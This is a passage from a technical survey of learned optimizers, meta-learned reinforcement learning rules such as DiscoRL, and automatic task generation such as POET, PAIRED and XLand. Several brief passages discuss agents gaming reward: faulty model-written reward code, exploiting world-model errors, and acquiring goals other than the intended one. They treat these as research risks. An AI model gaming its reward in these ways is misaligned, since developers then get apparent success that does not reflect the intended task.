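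VeLO did much better on validation, where it reached three of the four targets in time and Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from minimizing the training loss less thoroughly, which can prevent overfitting. Several of these workloads are prone to overfitting, in which a network fits its training data so closely that it gets worse on new data. VeLO's steps were also slower, so it completed fewer of them in the time allowed.

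The final losses fit this explanation. On image classification, VeLO's training loss was more than twice Adam's (0.105 against 0.047), but its validation loss was the lowest of all six optimizers. On the molecular data, it had the lowest training loss and the highest validation loss. VeLO's good validation scores are therefore real, but they may be weak evidence of how well it optimizes.

Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depend on the number of training steps the user specifies in advance. When they specified the full number, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but ran out of time on the advertising-click task. When they specified 75% of that number, it reached the target on the click task but ran out of time on the molecule task. Adam's learning-rate schedule in these tests also required a planned number of steps.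 But the true number was not always the best one to give VeLO, so a user might have to try several.

The re-evaluation by Rezk and colleagues undermines the case for using 4,000 TPU-months to train VeLO. That much compute is justified only if the optimizer saves time on new tasks, and on the four workloads they tested, Adam at its default settings reduced the training loss faster. The re-evaluation does not refute the original speed figures, because it did not repeat the VeLOdrome tests and four workloads are a small sample.

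### Celo and Celo2: less training and more design

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) tried to get an optimizer to generalize without training it at such a scale. They trained it for 24 GPU-hours on only four tasks. In each task, the optimizer trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 units to classify images shrunk to 8×8 pixels.

The researchers used task augmentation, as VeLO's training had, to make the four tasks behave like many more. Before each run, they drew a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000. They divided the network's initial weights by τ, then multiplied the stored weights by τ whenever the network used them. With τ = 10, a weight of 0.5 is stored as 0.05. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but the gradient for the stored weight is ten times larger, and any change to the stored weight has ten times the effect. The optimizer therefore has to handle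 gradients of very different sizes.

Training also had two stages. The outer loop first trained the update rule, then froze it and trained a scheduler, a small recurrent network that outputs a single overall step size.

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo on 17 tasks from VeLOdrome. They scored it on each task by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by Celo's, so a score above 1 means Celo did better. Celo averaged 1.20, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. It scored 1.07 without task augmentation and 0.89 when both parts were trained in a single stage. A smaller version of VeLO, trained on the same four tasks with task augmentation, scored 1.00. This suggests that Celo's design makes better use of limited training, but the original VeLO was trained far more. Each test run lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than the longest runs in Celo's training.

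In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute Celo's failure on large models to its learned scheduler. Their new version has no scheduler and leaves the step size to the user. Training it on the same four tasks took 4.5 GPU-hours. They estimate that training VeLO took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3.

Celo2 also normalizes the update. At each step, a small network outputs one number per weight, and Celo2 divides the numbers for each tensor by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. If the outputs for two weights are 3 and −4, the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54, and the normalized values are 0.85 and −1.13. Outputs of 300 and −400 would give the same values. The small network therefore determines the update's direction and the relative sizes of the changes, and the user's learning rate sets their overall size.

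This division plausibly explains much of the improvement. The right step size depends on the size of the network and the length of the run, so one learned on tiny networks is likely to be wrong for a large one. The direction of a good update seems to transfer better. On a language model with 30 million parameters, normalization lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. It had to be present during the optimizer's training, since adding it only afterwards gave a loss of 3.992. Task augmentation had a larger effect on the same test, where the loss without it was 4.417.

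Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the tasks Celo2 had learned from. Training was stable and reached a lower loss than with AdamW, a standard variant of Adam, whereas VeLO failed on this model. On an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in Celo2's training, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

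### How much of Celo2's performance is learned

Celo2 needs tuning, which VeLO was designed to eliminate. For the language models, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three weight decay settings, while VeLO ran without tuning. Celo2's best learning rate fell from 0.000464 for the 30-million-parameter model to 0.00002 for the largest one, a factor of about 23, so users have to find a suitable rate for each model. AdamW's best rate fell by a factor of nearly 100 over the same range, so Celo2 isn't unusually sensitive to model size.

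Celo2 also uses part of Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. A few directions can dominate the update to a weight matrix, so Muon uses orthogonalization to even out their strength and make the rarer ones count for more. Celo2 applies the same procedure to its network's output and, like Muon, uses Adam for some parameters, such as biases.

One test comes close to isolating the effect of Celo2's learned network. Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in what it orthogonalized. The Celo2 version orthogonalized the learned network's output, whereas Muon orthogonalizes an average of past gradients. The Celo2 version reached a validation loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon, so at this size the learned network was barely better than a simple average. The network may still explain much of Celo2's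 stability, since a version without orthogonalization or Adam also trained the model stably, though to a higher loss.

Outer training normally starts every run from random weights, so it uses much of its compute on early steps that the learned optimizer already handles well. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with a method called ELO, which saves the network at the point where its loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from such a point. These harder starting points made outer training unstable at first, so ELO has the optimizer begin by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually shifts to training it on results. Muon was the best optimizer for Celo2 to imitate.

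Celo2 trained with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest validation loss, although ELO still improved on the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. This admission is somewhat more credible because they have an interest in the method, as one of them co-wrote *Celo2* and another co-wrote *VeLO*.

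Celo2 predicts that training on more and larger tasks would help. VeLO's results are discouraging, since it had thousands of times more training and still failed on large models. But VeLO lacked the normalized output that seems to have helped Celo2, and none of these experiments combines normalized output with large-scale training.

### Learning what an agent should learn

A weight optimizer starts from a gradient, so someone must already have defined the error to be reduced. Defining that error is harder in reinforcement learning, because a reward does not indicate which action the agent should have taken. Most hand-written algorithms address this with a value function, which predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current state onwards.

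Temporal-difference learning is a common way to train the value function. Suppose the agent predicts a value of 7, receives a reward of 1 and then predicts a value of 10 for the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the first prediction is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the agent should raise its estimate of 7. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping.

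In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues used an outer loop to search for a replacement for the usual hand-designed update rule. Their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) determines both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. They noted that it was still an open question whether this approach could find alternatives to concepts as basic as value functions.

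LPG learned its own form of bootstrapping. It also reached what its designers call "non-trivial performance" on Atari games after training only on toy environments. Although the performance claim is modest, this generality is striking because Atari games are much more complex than the environments LPG trained on.

### How DiscoRL finds its rule

DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) presented in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applies the idea on a much larger scale. The learned rule takes the form of a neural network, called the meta-network, and works as follows:

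1. A population of agents plays in many different environments. Each agent's network outputs a policy and a set of predictions. Some of the predictions have no preset meaning and are at first just numbers.
2. The meta-network processes an agent's recent experience and outputs targets, which are the values that the policy and the predictions should move towards.
3. The agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.
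4. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents updated in this way earn more reward.

The last step relies on a meta-gradient, which measures how a change in the rule would affect the reward of an agent trained by it. Let η be a weight of the meta-network, w a weight of the agent after its update, and J the agent's expected return. For this pair of weights, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = dJ/dw × dw/dη.

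If raising the rule's parameter η slightly would have raised the agent's weight w by a tenth as much, and each unit of w adds 5 to the return, the meta-gradient is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the outer loop should raise η. In a real system, the meta-gradient sums these effects over all the agent's weights. VeLO's outer loop only compared the final losses of whole runs, but a meta-gradient traces the rule's influence through the agent's updates. DiscoRL combines the meta-gradients of many agents in different environments, which favors changes to the rule that help in many environments over those that help in a single game.

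Predictions with no preset meaning can come to carry information that is useful for learning, because the outer loop keeps whatever targets lead to better agents. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's predictions identified important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which measures how undecided the agent will be between its actions. That entropy is a different kind of quantity from the sum of expected rewards that a value function usually predicts.

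### DiscoRL's results

The Disco57 rule scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, according to davidlxu's *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, and a score of 1 corresponds to human performance. The paper's abstract, which appears in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, claims that the rule surpassed all existing rules on Atari.

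The outer loop used Atari games to discover the rule, so this score does not show that the rule works elsewhere. Better evidence comes from davidlxu's report that Disco57 also transferred to three benchmarks not used in its discovery, which were ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered in a more varied set of environments and performed better. This suggests that a wider range of training tasks improves the rule, and Huang and colleagues hope the same will be true for weight optimizers.

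It is less clear how much of DiscoRL's success comes from its particular method of learning the update rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between such methods. Another method might have done as well with the same environments and computing power.

### How general the rules are

DiscoRL's rule and Celo2 both work well outside their training tasks, but the new tasks differ from the training tasks in different ways. For DiscoRL's rule, the main change is a new environment, with new images and a new way to earn reward, while for Celo2 it is a larger network and a longer run. VeLO worked well on some new kinds of network, including a method for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, but failed on larger networks and longer runs. A label such as "general-purpose" hides these differences,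 so a developer who wants to use a learned rule needs to know which aspects of the new task lie outside the rule's training.

Celo2 is reliable and takes little compute to train largely because its designers reduced what the outer loop has to learn. They fixed the size of the update, borrowed orthogonalization from Muon, and gave control of the step size back to the user. The drop from 4,000 TPU-months to 4.5 GPU-hours therefore does not mean that learned optimizers can now be produced with almost no effort.

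VeLO and DiscoRL show that an outer loop can find useful learning procedures that nobody specified, such as VeLO's step-size schedule and DiscoRL's unusual predictions. But this history is weak evidence about how likely learned optimization is to arise when nobody intends it, because in all these systems the designers connected the learned network's output to another network's training. An ordinary language model has no such connection. The closest thing it could develop by accident is an inner loop that works through its activations, as in RL².

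### Whether the rules have goals about the world

These experiments give no sign that a learned weight optimizer has a goal about the world. Celo2's network receives a gradient, a weight and running averages of past gradients, and outputs a number. It has no information about what the trained network is for. VeLO also receives the loss and the fraction of the run completed, and its LSTM has a memory. A learned schedule tied to that fraction would be enough to produce VeLO's late drop in loss, which can look like planning. Metz and colleagues describe learned optimizers as often even harder to understand than hand-designed ones, and they list reverse-engineering VeLO's techniques as future work. Some internal search therefore remains possible, but the results can be explained without it.

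An optimizer without goals can still affect what the trained network learns. On the image task in the re-evaluation, VeLO and Adam trained networks on the same data with the same objective, but VeLO's network had a higher training loss and a lower validation loss. In principle, a learned optimizer could also affect which of several goals an agent acquires when all of them earn the same reward, as with the doors and the red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. None of these experiments tested this, and hand-designed optimizers could have such effects too.

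DiscoRL's rule bears more directly on questions about goals because it sets the targets for an agent's policy. The agent moves towards these targets and has no separate instruction to maximize reward. During discovery, the outer loop scored the rule on how much reward agents earned, so it corrected any targets that led them away from reward. That correction is gone when someone later uses the fixed rule in a new environment. If the rule then sets poor targets, the most likely result is an agent that learns badly, as VeLO's ant did when it only stood still. An agent that became skilled at something other than earning reward would be more worrying. A high score in a new environment makes this unlikely there, but it does not show what agents would learn from the same rule in an environment where nobody has measured the result.

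## Generating the training tasks automatically

DiscoRL found a better rule when trained on more varied environments, and both RL² and VeLO did worse in situations their training tasks had left out. The choice of tasks therefore limits what an outer loop can produce. A system also learns little more from a fixed set of tasks once it has mastered them.

Developers can add tasks by hand, but *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that listing every relevant arrangement may be impractical even for a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin. Domain randomization avoids the list by drawing the environment's settings at random, but it rarely produces structure. If each cell of a grid has a one-in-four chance of being a wall, a particular straight wall of ten cells appears in about one grid in a million.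 Random drawing also ignores the agent's progress, so many levels are trivial or far too hard for it.

### How POET invents obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019) built Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm that creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot while training networks to cross them. A few numbers describe each course, including the ranges of gap widths and stump heights and the roughness of the ground. The robot earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting and for using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

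POET keeps a population of pairs, each made up of one course and one network, and works as follows:

1. Start with flat ground and a random network.
2. Train each network on its own course with evolution strategies, the method that trained VeLO.
3. At intervals, pick courses whose networks score at least 200 and mutate them by changing some of their numbers. A mutation might widen the largest gap by 0.4. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's network.
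4. Discard a new course if that network scores below 50, which suggests the course is too hard, or above 300, which suggests it is too easy.
5. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
6. Starting with the most novel course, try out the networks from all other courses on it and keep the best one. Apply the 50–300 test again and admit the courses that pass, up to a limit. If the population is full, retire the oldest pairs.
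7. At intervals, test every network on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visiting network beats the resident one, a copy replaces it.

The lower limit of 50 is well below the 230 needed to solve a course, so POET admits courses that no current network can solve but that one might learn to solve with further training.

### The walking-robot experiments

To test whether the gradual build-up was necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on five courses that POET had solved. They used the same optimizer and ran it five times on each course, for up to 16,000 steps per run. POET's networks scored above 230 on all five.

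| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Steep stairs | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The directly trained networks learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stand still until time ran out. Standing still avoided the 100-point penalty for falling, and small changes to the network could not improve the score.

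A stronger control used a direct-path curriculum, which began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings a step towards those of a POET course each time the network scored 200. Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three thresholds (for stump height, gap width and roughness) they crossed. They measured the control by how close the hardest course it solved came to the target. The control often reached targets that crossed one threshold but failed on those that crossed two or three.

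The control trained for as many steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target. That count leaves out POET's other branches, so the comparison somewhat understates how much training POET needed. Every target was also a course that POET had already solved. The experiment therefore shows that POET can solve courses that a direct curriculum cannot, but, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that POET could solve a difficult course chosen in advance.

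Transfer between courses seems to explain much of the success. In one run, the network on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. The kneeling network reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses at the highest level of difficulty.

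### Where POET runs out, and Enhanced POET

POET depends on choices made for this one robot. The limits of 50 and 300 make sense only for the robot's scoring system. The novelty measure compares the numbers that describe each course, so it may rate two courses as different even when they pose the same challenge. These numbers also describe only a few kinds of obstacle, so the supply of new challenges eventually runs out.

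In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured whether the system was still producing new tasks. They kept a running count of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any network so far and that the system later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The networks' scores can stay high after the tasks stop being new, so a developer who looked only at scores could miss the change.

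Enhanced POET measures a course's novelty by how the existing networks rank on it. Ranks are scaled to run from 0.5 for first place to −0.5 for last, so if networks A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, their ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5). If they finish in the same order on slightly rougher ground, the distance between the two courses is zero. If a course with stumps reverses the order, the ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and the distance from the flat course is √2, or about 1.41. This measure doesn't require a description of features such as stumps or gaps, but with the original terrain it took about 82% more computation to produce the same range of courses than a measure based on those features.

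A small neural network now sets the terrain's height at each horizontal position, so obstacles can take almost any shape. With these changes, the number of new courses solved kept rising through all 60,000 iterations, although slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, and they expect even this terrain to run out of crossable challenges eventually. One run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

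POET also tends to produce specialists, each good at its own kind of course. To produce a single general learner, an algorithm has to choose levels that help one agent improve across the whole range of levels.

### PAIRED and the use of regret

One way to find useful levels is to reward a second network, the teacher, for building levels where the agent does badly, but the teacher can then succeed by building impossible ones. Dennis and colleagues saw this problem with a simulated hopping robot whose adversary could push on its joints. Once the adversary reached full strength during training, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

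Regret avoids this problem in principle. In a maze with no route to the goal, even the best policy earns nothing, so the agent's regret is zero. Since the best policy for a solvable maze is usually unknown, Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, puts a second agent in its place, called the antagonist:

1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the blocks one at a time.
2. The main agent and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
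3. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return.
4. Training rewards the teacher and the antagonist for raising this number and the main agent for lowering it.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.8 and the main agent averages 0.3, the estimate is 0.5. The estimate is 0 for an impossible maze, where both agents score 0, and for a maze that both solve equally well. If faster solutions earn higher returns, the teacher does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main agent cannot. As the main agent masters simple mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones.

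Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved 40% of trials in one called Labyrinth and 18% in another called Maze. Agents trained against a teacher that minimized their reward solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

In theory, if PAIRED's training reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the agent follows a minimax regret policy, which makes its worst regret on any level as small as possible. This guarantee is why some researchers hope that regret-based training can protect against wrong goals, but such training may never reach equilibrium.

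The estimate can fail because the antagonist is only another learner. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward for building it. Estimated regret would then fall towards zero during training while the agent kept failing on separate test mazes, and without those tests the fall would look like success.

### Prioritized level replay

The teacher in PAIRED is hard to train because it has to place dozens of blocks before it gets any feedback on the maze. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) uses no teacher. It trains the agent on randomly generated levels, scores each one by how much the agent could still learn from it, and replays high-scoring levels more often.

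The score is the average size of the agent's value error, which is the gap between the return it predicted and an updated estimate based on what happened. Jiang and colleagues reason that this error is small on levels the agent always solves or always fails, because it can predict the outcome, and large on levels it is just beginning to solve.

A level's chance of replay is

(1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_stale,

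where P_score depends on how the level's score ranks, P_stale grows with the time since the agent last played it, and ρ sets the balance. The second term matters because a score describes the agent as it was on its last visit. With the settings for Procgen, the set of games with generated levels, the top-ranked level gets 1,024 times the score-based weight of the next one. A level that had dropped down the ranking would hardly ever get a new score without the staleness term. In the experiments, replay improved test performance only when both terms were active.

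Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on new levels. Replay raised the average test return by 28% over uniform sampling, with statistically significant gains in 10 games. Adding a method that alters the agent's input images during training raised the gain to 76%. In two maze environments, replay shifted from easier levels to harder ones without any information about their difficulty, although in one of them a useful order emerged only after about 4,000 updates.

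The method goes wrong if a level's score stays high no matter how often the agent plays it. Jiang and colleagues warn that replay could then narrow to a few levels and cause overfitting. The same levels would appear repeatedly in the log without their scores falling.

### ACCEL: editing levels that already work

Replay can only pick from randomly generated levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCEL, a method that combines replay with POET's mutations. ACCEL trains the agent on a high-scoring level, makes a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing a block, and then runs the agent on the edited version without training it. If the estimated regret on the edited level is high enough, ACCEL adds that level to the store for replay.

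Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more blocks and longer routes than the other methods. Its agents came close to solving every human-designed test maze, while those trained with replay alone solved less than 80%. Parker-Holder and colleagues also report that ACCEL produced courses for the two-legged robot about as complex as POET's, using less than 0.05% as many simulation steps. They compared only the courses because they considered POET-style populations to require too much computation to run as a baseline.

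ACCEL relies on small edits changing regret only a little. But one added block can make a useful maze impossible by closing the only route to the goal. If this happened often, few edited levels would enter the store and the mazes would stop getting more complex.

### Estimates that do not track regret

These methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. ACCEL uses positive value loss, which counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. Another common estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the agent's predicted return, averaged over the steps of the episode.

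Both estimates of regret depend on good predictions. Suppose an agent always solves a certain maze and earns the maximum reward of 0.9, but predicts only 0.5 on average because it cannot see how close the goal is. The MaxMC estimate is then 0.4, although the true regret is zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this kind of error in a simulated robot-navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels that ranged evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared the regret estimates with learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for a level solved half the time, and 0 for one solved always or never. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also gave high priority to levels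 the agent had already mastered. Much of the training therefore went to levels where the agent had little left to learn.

An alternative, Sampling For Learnability, regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. By default, half of each training batch comes from this store and half from new random levels. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar average success on random solvable levels, but Sampling For Learnability did clearly better on the levels where each agent was weakest. With several robots, the regret-based methods did not beat training on random levels, while Sampling For Learnability beat both. It also beat random levels and prioritized level replay on XLand-MiniGrid, a set of meta-learning tasks, so the choice of levels can affect an in-context learner too.

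In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues could also compute true regret by using only solvable levels and scoring each by its failure rate. Agents trained on the levels with the highest true regret did about as well as those trained on learnability, so the weakness there was in the estimates of regret, not in the idea of training on high-regret levels. The learnability method applies only to tasks that end in clear success or failure, and it needs a simulator fast enough for all the extra test runs.

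Developers can easily detect the fault by recording the agent's success rate on each replayed level. If most of the rates are near 100%, the score is prioritizing tasks the agent has already mastered. Developers could not tell this from the regret estimates alone.

### Learning that stalls even with perfect regret

Even perfect estimates would leave a problem, which Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate with T-shaped mazes in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The goal is in the left or right arm, and the agent cannot see which. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

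If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected return is 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q when it is on the right. An agent that knew the goal's location would earn 1, so the regrets are 2 − 2q and 2q. The larger of the two is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1, so training cannot reduce the worst-case regret below 1.

If the training levels also include ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the agent's regret in those mazes is at most 0.9, even if it never finds the goal. A teacher that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep choosing T-mazes, even though the agent has nothing left to learn there and could still improve in ordinary mazes. The agent satisfies the minimax regret guarantee but may still be useless in an ordinary maze. In the training record, regret would stay high on the same small group of levels while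 performance on all others stopped improving.

This matters for in-context learners because exploration has the same effect on regret. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which, its first pull earns 0.4 less on average than that of a policy that knows the better arm. Even a Bayes-optimal learner has some of this regret, so selecting tasks by regret can favor those where exploration unavoidably loses a lot of reward over those where the agent could still improve.

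Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi, which solves the problem in stages. Once training has settled on the T-mazes, ReMiDi fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can occur there, removes those levels from the teacher's options, and starts a new round on the rest. They prove that each round keeps the original guarantee and never worsens the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. They also report that their agents kept learning where ordinary regret-based training stalled. However, repeating the rounds until every level has come up is infeasible in practice, and ReMiDi cannot change the agent's behaviour in a situation that looks exactly like one from an earlier round.

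### Tasks chosen or built by other models

All these methods search a space that a person has defined, such as the positions of blocks. Such spaces contain endless variations that an agent could learn from but that hardly matter, and a measure of difficulty or regret cannot filter them out.

OMNI (2023) uses a language model to make this judgment. The model receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and picks others that would be interesting to learn next. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), also has language models write the code for new simulated environments, including their rewards. The models use an archive of earlier tasks to propose new ones and reject any that are too similar.

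Tasks that a language model classifies as different may still require the same skill. Enhanced POET's novelty measure could detect this, because a varied group of agents would rank in the same order on each of those tasks. Faulty reward code is a more serious risk. If a task's description asks the agent to push a box onto a platform but its code rewards touching the box, the agent can earn a high return without doing the task. The reward curve would not show the problem, so developers would need to check the agent's behaviour separately. POET's designers wrote a single reward function for all courses. If developers instead let a model write the rewards and don't review them, they don't know what the outer objective is.

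World models can also replace the program code. A world model is a network trained to predict what an agent will observe after each action, so an agent can act inside its predictions as it would in a game. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a text prompt into a world that a user can explore in real time for a few minutes. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a world model and uses prioritized level replay to choose which generated worlds to revisit.

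With this combination, a large value error can mean either that the agent has something to learn or that the world model has made an implausible prediction. In the second case, replay would send the agent back to the places where the generated world is least accurate, and the agent could learn to exploit the errors. Its return would then rise in the generated worlds but not in the real environment, so developers need to test it there regularly.

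## Training one agent across a very large space of games

Most of these methods generated variations on one kind of task, such as an obstacle course or a maze. DeepMind's XLand project applied the same approach to a much wider range of games and trained a single agent on them. The 2021 version had to play unfamiliar games on its first attempt. Its successor, AdA, also had to discover hidden rules and improve over several attempts, which makes it similar to RL² but much larger.

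### How XLand builds a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand as a simulated 3D environment that players see in first person. Each task combines a world, a game and the other players.

The world is the starting layout. A program arranges floor tiles and ramps at different heights, then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colors. Each player has one of two gadgets. The first freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the second removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting position. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

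The game gives each player a goal made of predicates, which are statements about the world that are either true or false. "I am holding a purple sphere" and "the black cube is on the red floor" are examples. A goal can offer several options, each of which requires one or more predicates to be true at once. If φᵢⱼ is 1 when predicate j of option i is true and 0 otherwise, the reward at each step is

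r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ.

Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent". An agent near the yellow sphere with empty hands gets min(0, 1) = 0 for the first option. If it can also see an opponent, the second option gives 1, so its reward for that step is 1. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so an agent can earn at most 900.

This format covers many familiar games, such as hide and seek, in which one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. There are about 200 predicates, so goals with three options of three predicates each allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. However, the games all use the same controls, physics and kinds of object.

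The agent receives the image and its own goal as inputs, but not the other players' goals or its own reward. The outer loop uses the reward to adjust the weights, while the agent has to judge from what it sees whether it has met its goal.

### How the training adapts to the agent

To filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard, Stooke and colleagues had the agent play each proposed task ten times before training on it, and did the same with a control policy that acts at random. The task passes only if it meets three conditions:

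1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin.
3. The random policy scores poorly.

For example, the thresholds might exclude any task where the agent ever scores above 450 or where the random policy averages 5 or more. The second condition removes impossible tasks, because nothing the agent does in them can affect its score.

XLand's thresholds changed during training, whereas POET's designers set similar limits by hand. Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, a copy of the stronger agent with slightly altered thresholds replaced the weaker one.

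Stooke and colleagues trained five generations this way. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one, a technique called distillation, and that agent also joined the pool of co-players. To check that the benefit did not come only from longer training, they kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth still did better.

The first two generations had a different objective, designed to encourage exploration. An agent that cannot see its reward risks losing it by moving things around, since the current arrangement may already satisfy the goal. Stooke and colleagues therefore rewarded these agents for every change in the ordinary reward:

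reward for exploration = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|.

An agent whose goal was to hold a sphere had to pick it up, put it down and pick it up again to keep earning reward. By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned some ordinary reward in 91% of test tasks but was still not very good at most of them. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

### Why progress is measured in percentiles

An average score would be misleading here because games offer very different amounts of reward. Suppose the best possible return is 800 in one game and 20 in another. An agent that improves from 700 to 750 in the first game gains more points than one that improves from 0 to 20 in the second, although the second agent has gone from complete failure to perfect play. The lowest score on any task would also be a poor measure, because a single impossible task would keep it at zero.

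Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score in each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they obtained from a mixture of trained agents. They then compared agents by the percentiles of these normalized scores. A 10th percentile of 82%, for example, means that the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in about nine games out of ten. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile up to the median and higher at one or more, so an agent could not make up for failing at many games by excelling at a few.

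The reference comes from other trained agents, so a score of 100% does not mean perfect play. It also isn't a comparison with people.

### The results on unseen games

Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. The test set had 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues excluded its games and worlds, and close variants of them, from training.

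The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Its 10th percentile score was 82%, up from 23% after the second generation, and its median was 112%, up from 79%. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks where it earned nothing and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. Some required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object. But a single rewarding step out of 900 counts as earning some reward, so the percentiles are better evidence of competence than the claim that the agent participates in every solvable test task.

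Performance depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. In a setup similar to the third generation, removing the task filter lowered the 10th percentile by about 65%. New agents that Stooke and colleagues trained without the filter or the exploration reward learned nothing useful.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek, and kept all of them out of the agent's initial training. On a selection of these tasks, the agent earned about 39% of the maximum 900 points without further training. After another 100 million training steps on each task, which took about 30 minutes, it earned 77%. Networks trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes earned 9%, and scored nothing on most of the tasks. This shows that the agent's skills transfer well to new tasks, but the improvement from extra training is not evidence of an inner loop, because that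 training changed the agent's weights.

### What the trial and error shows

In one hand-written task, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without putting the black and yellow cubes near each other. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it reached a correct arrangement and stopped.

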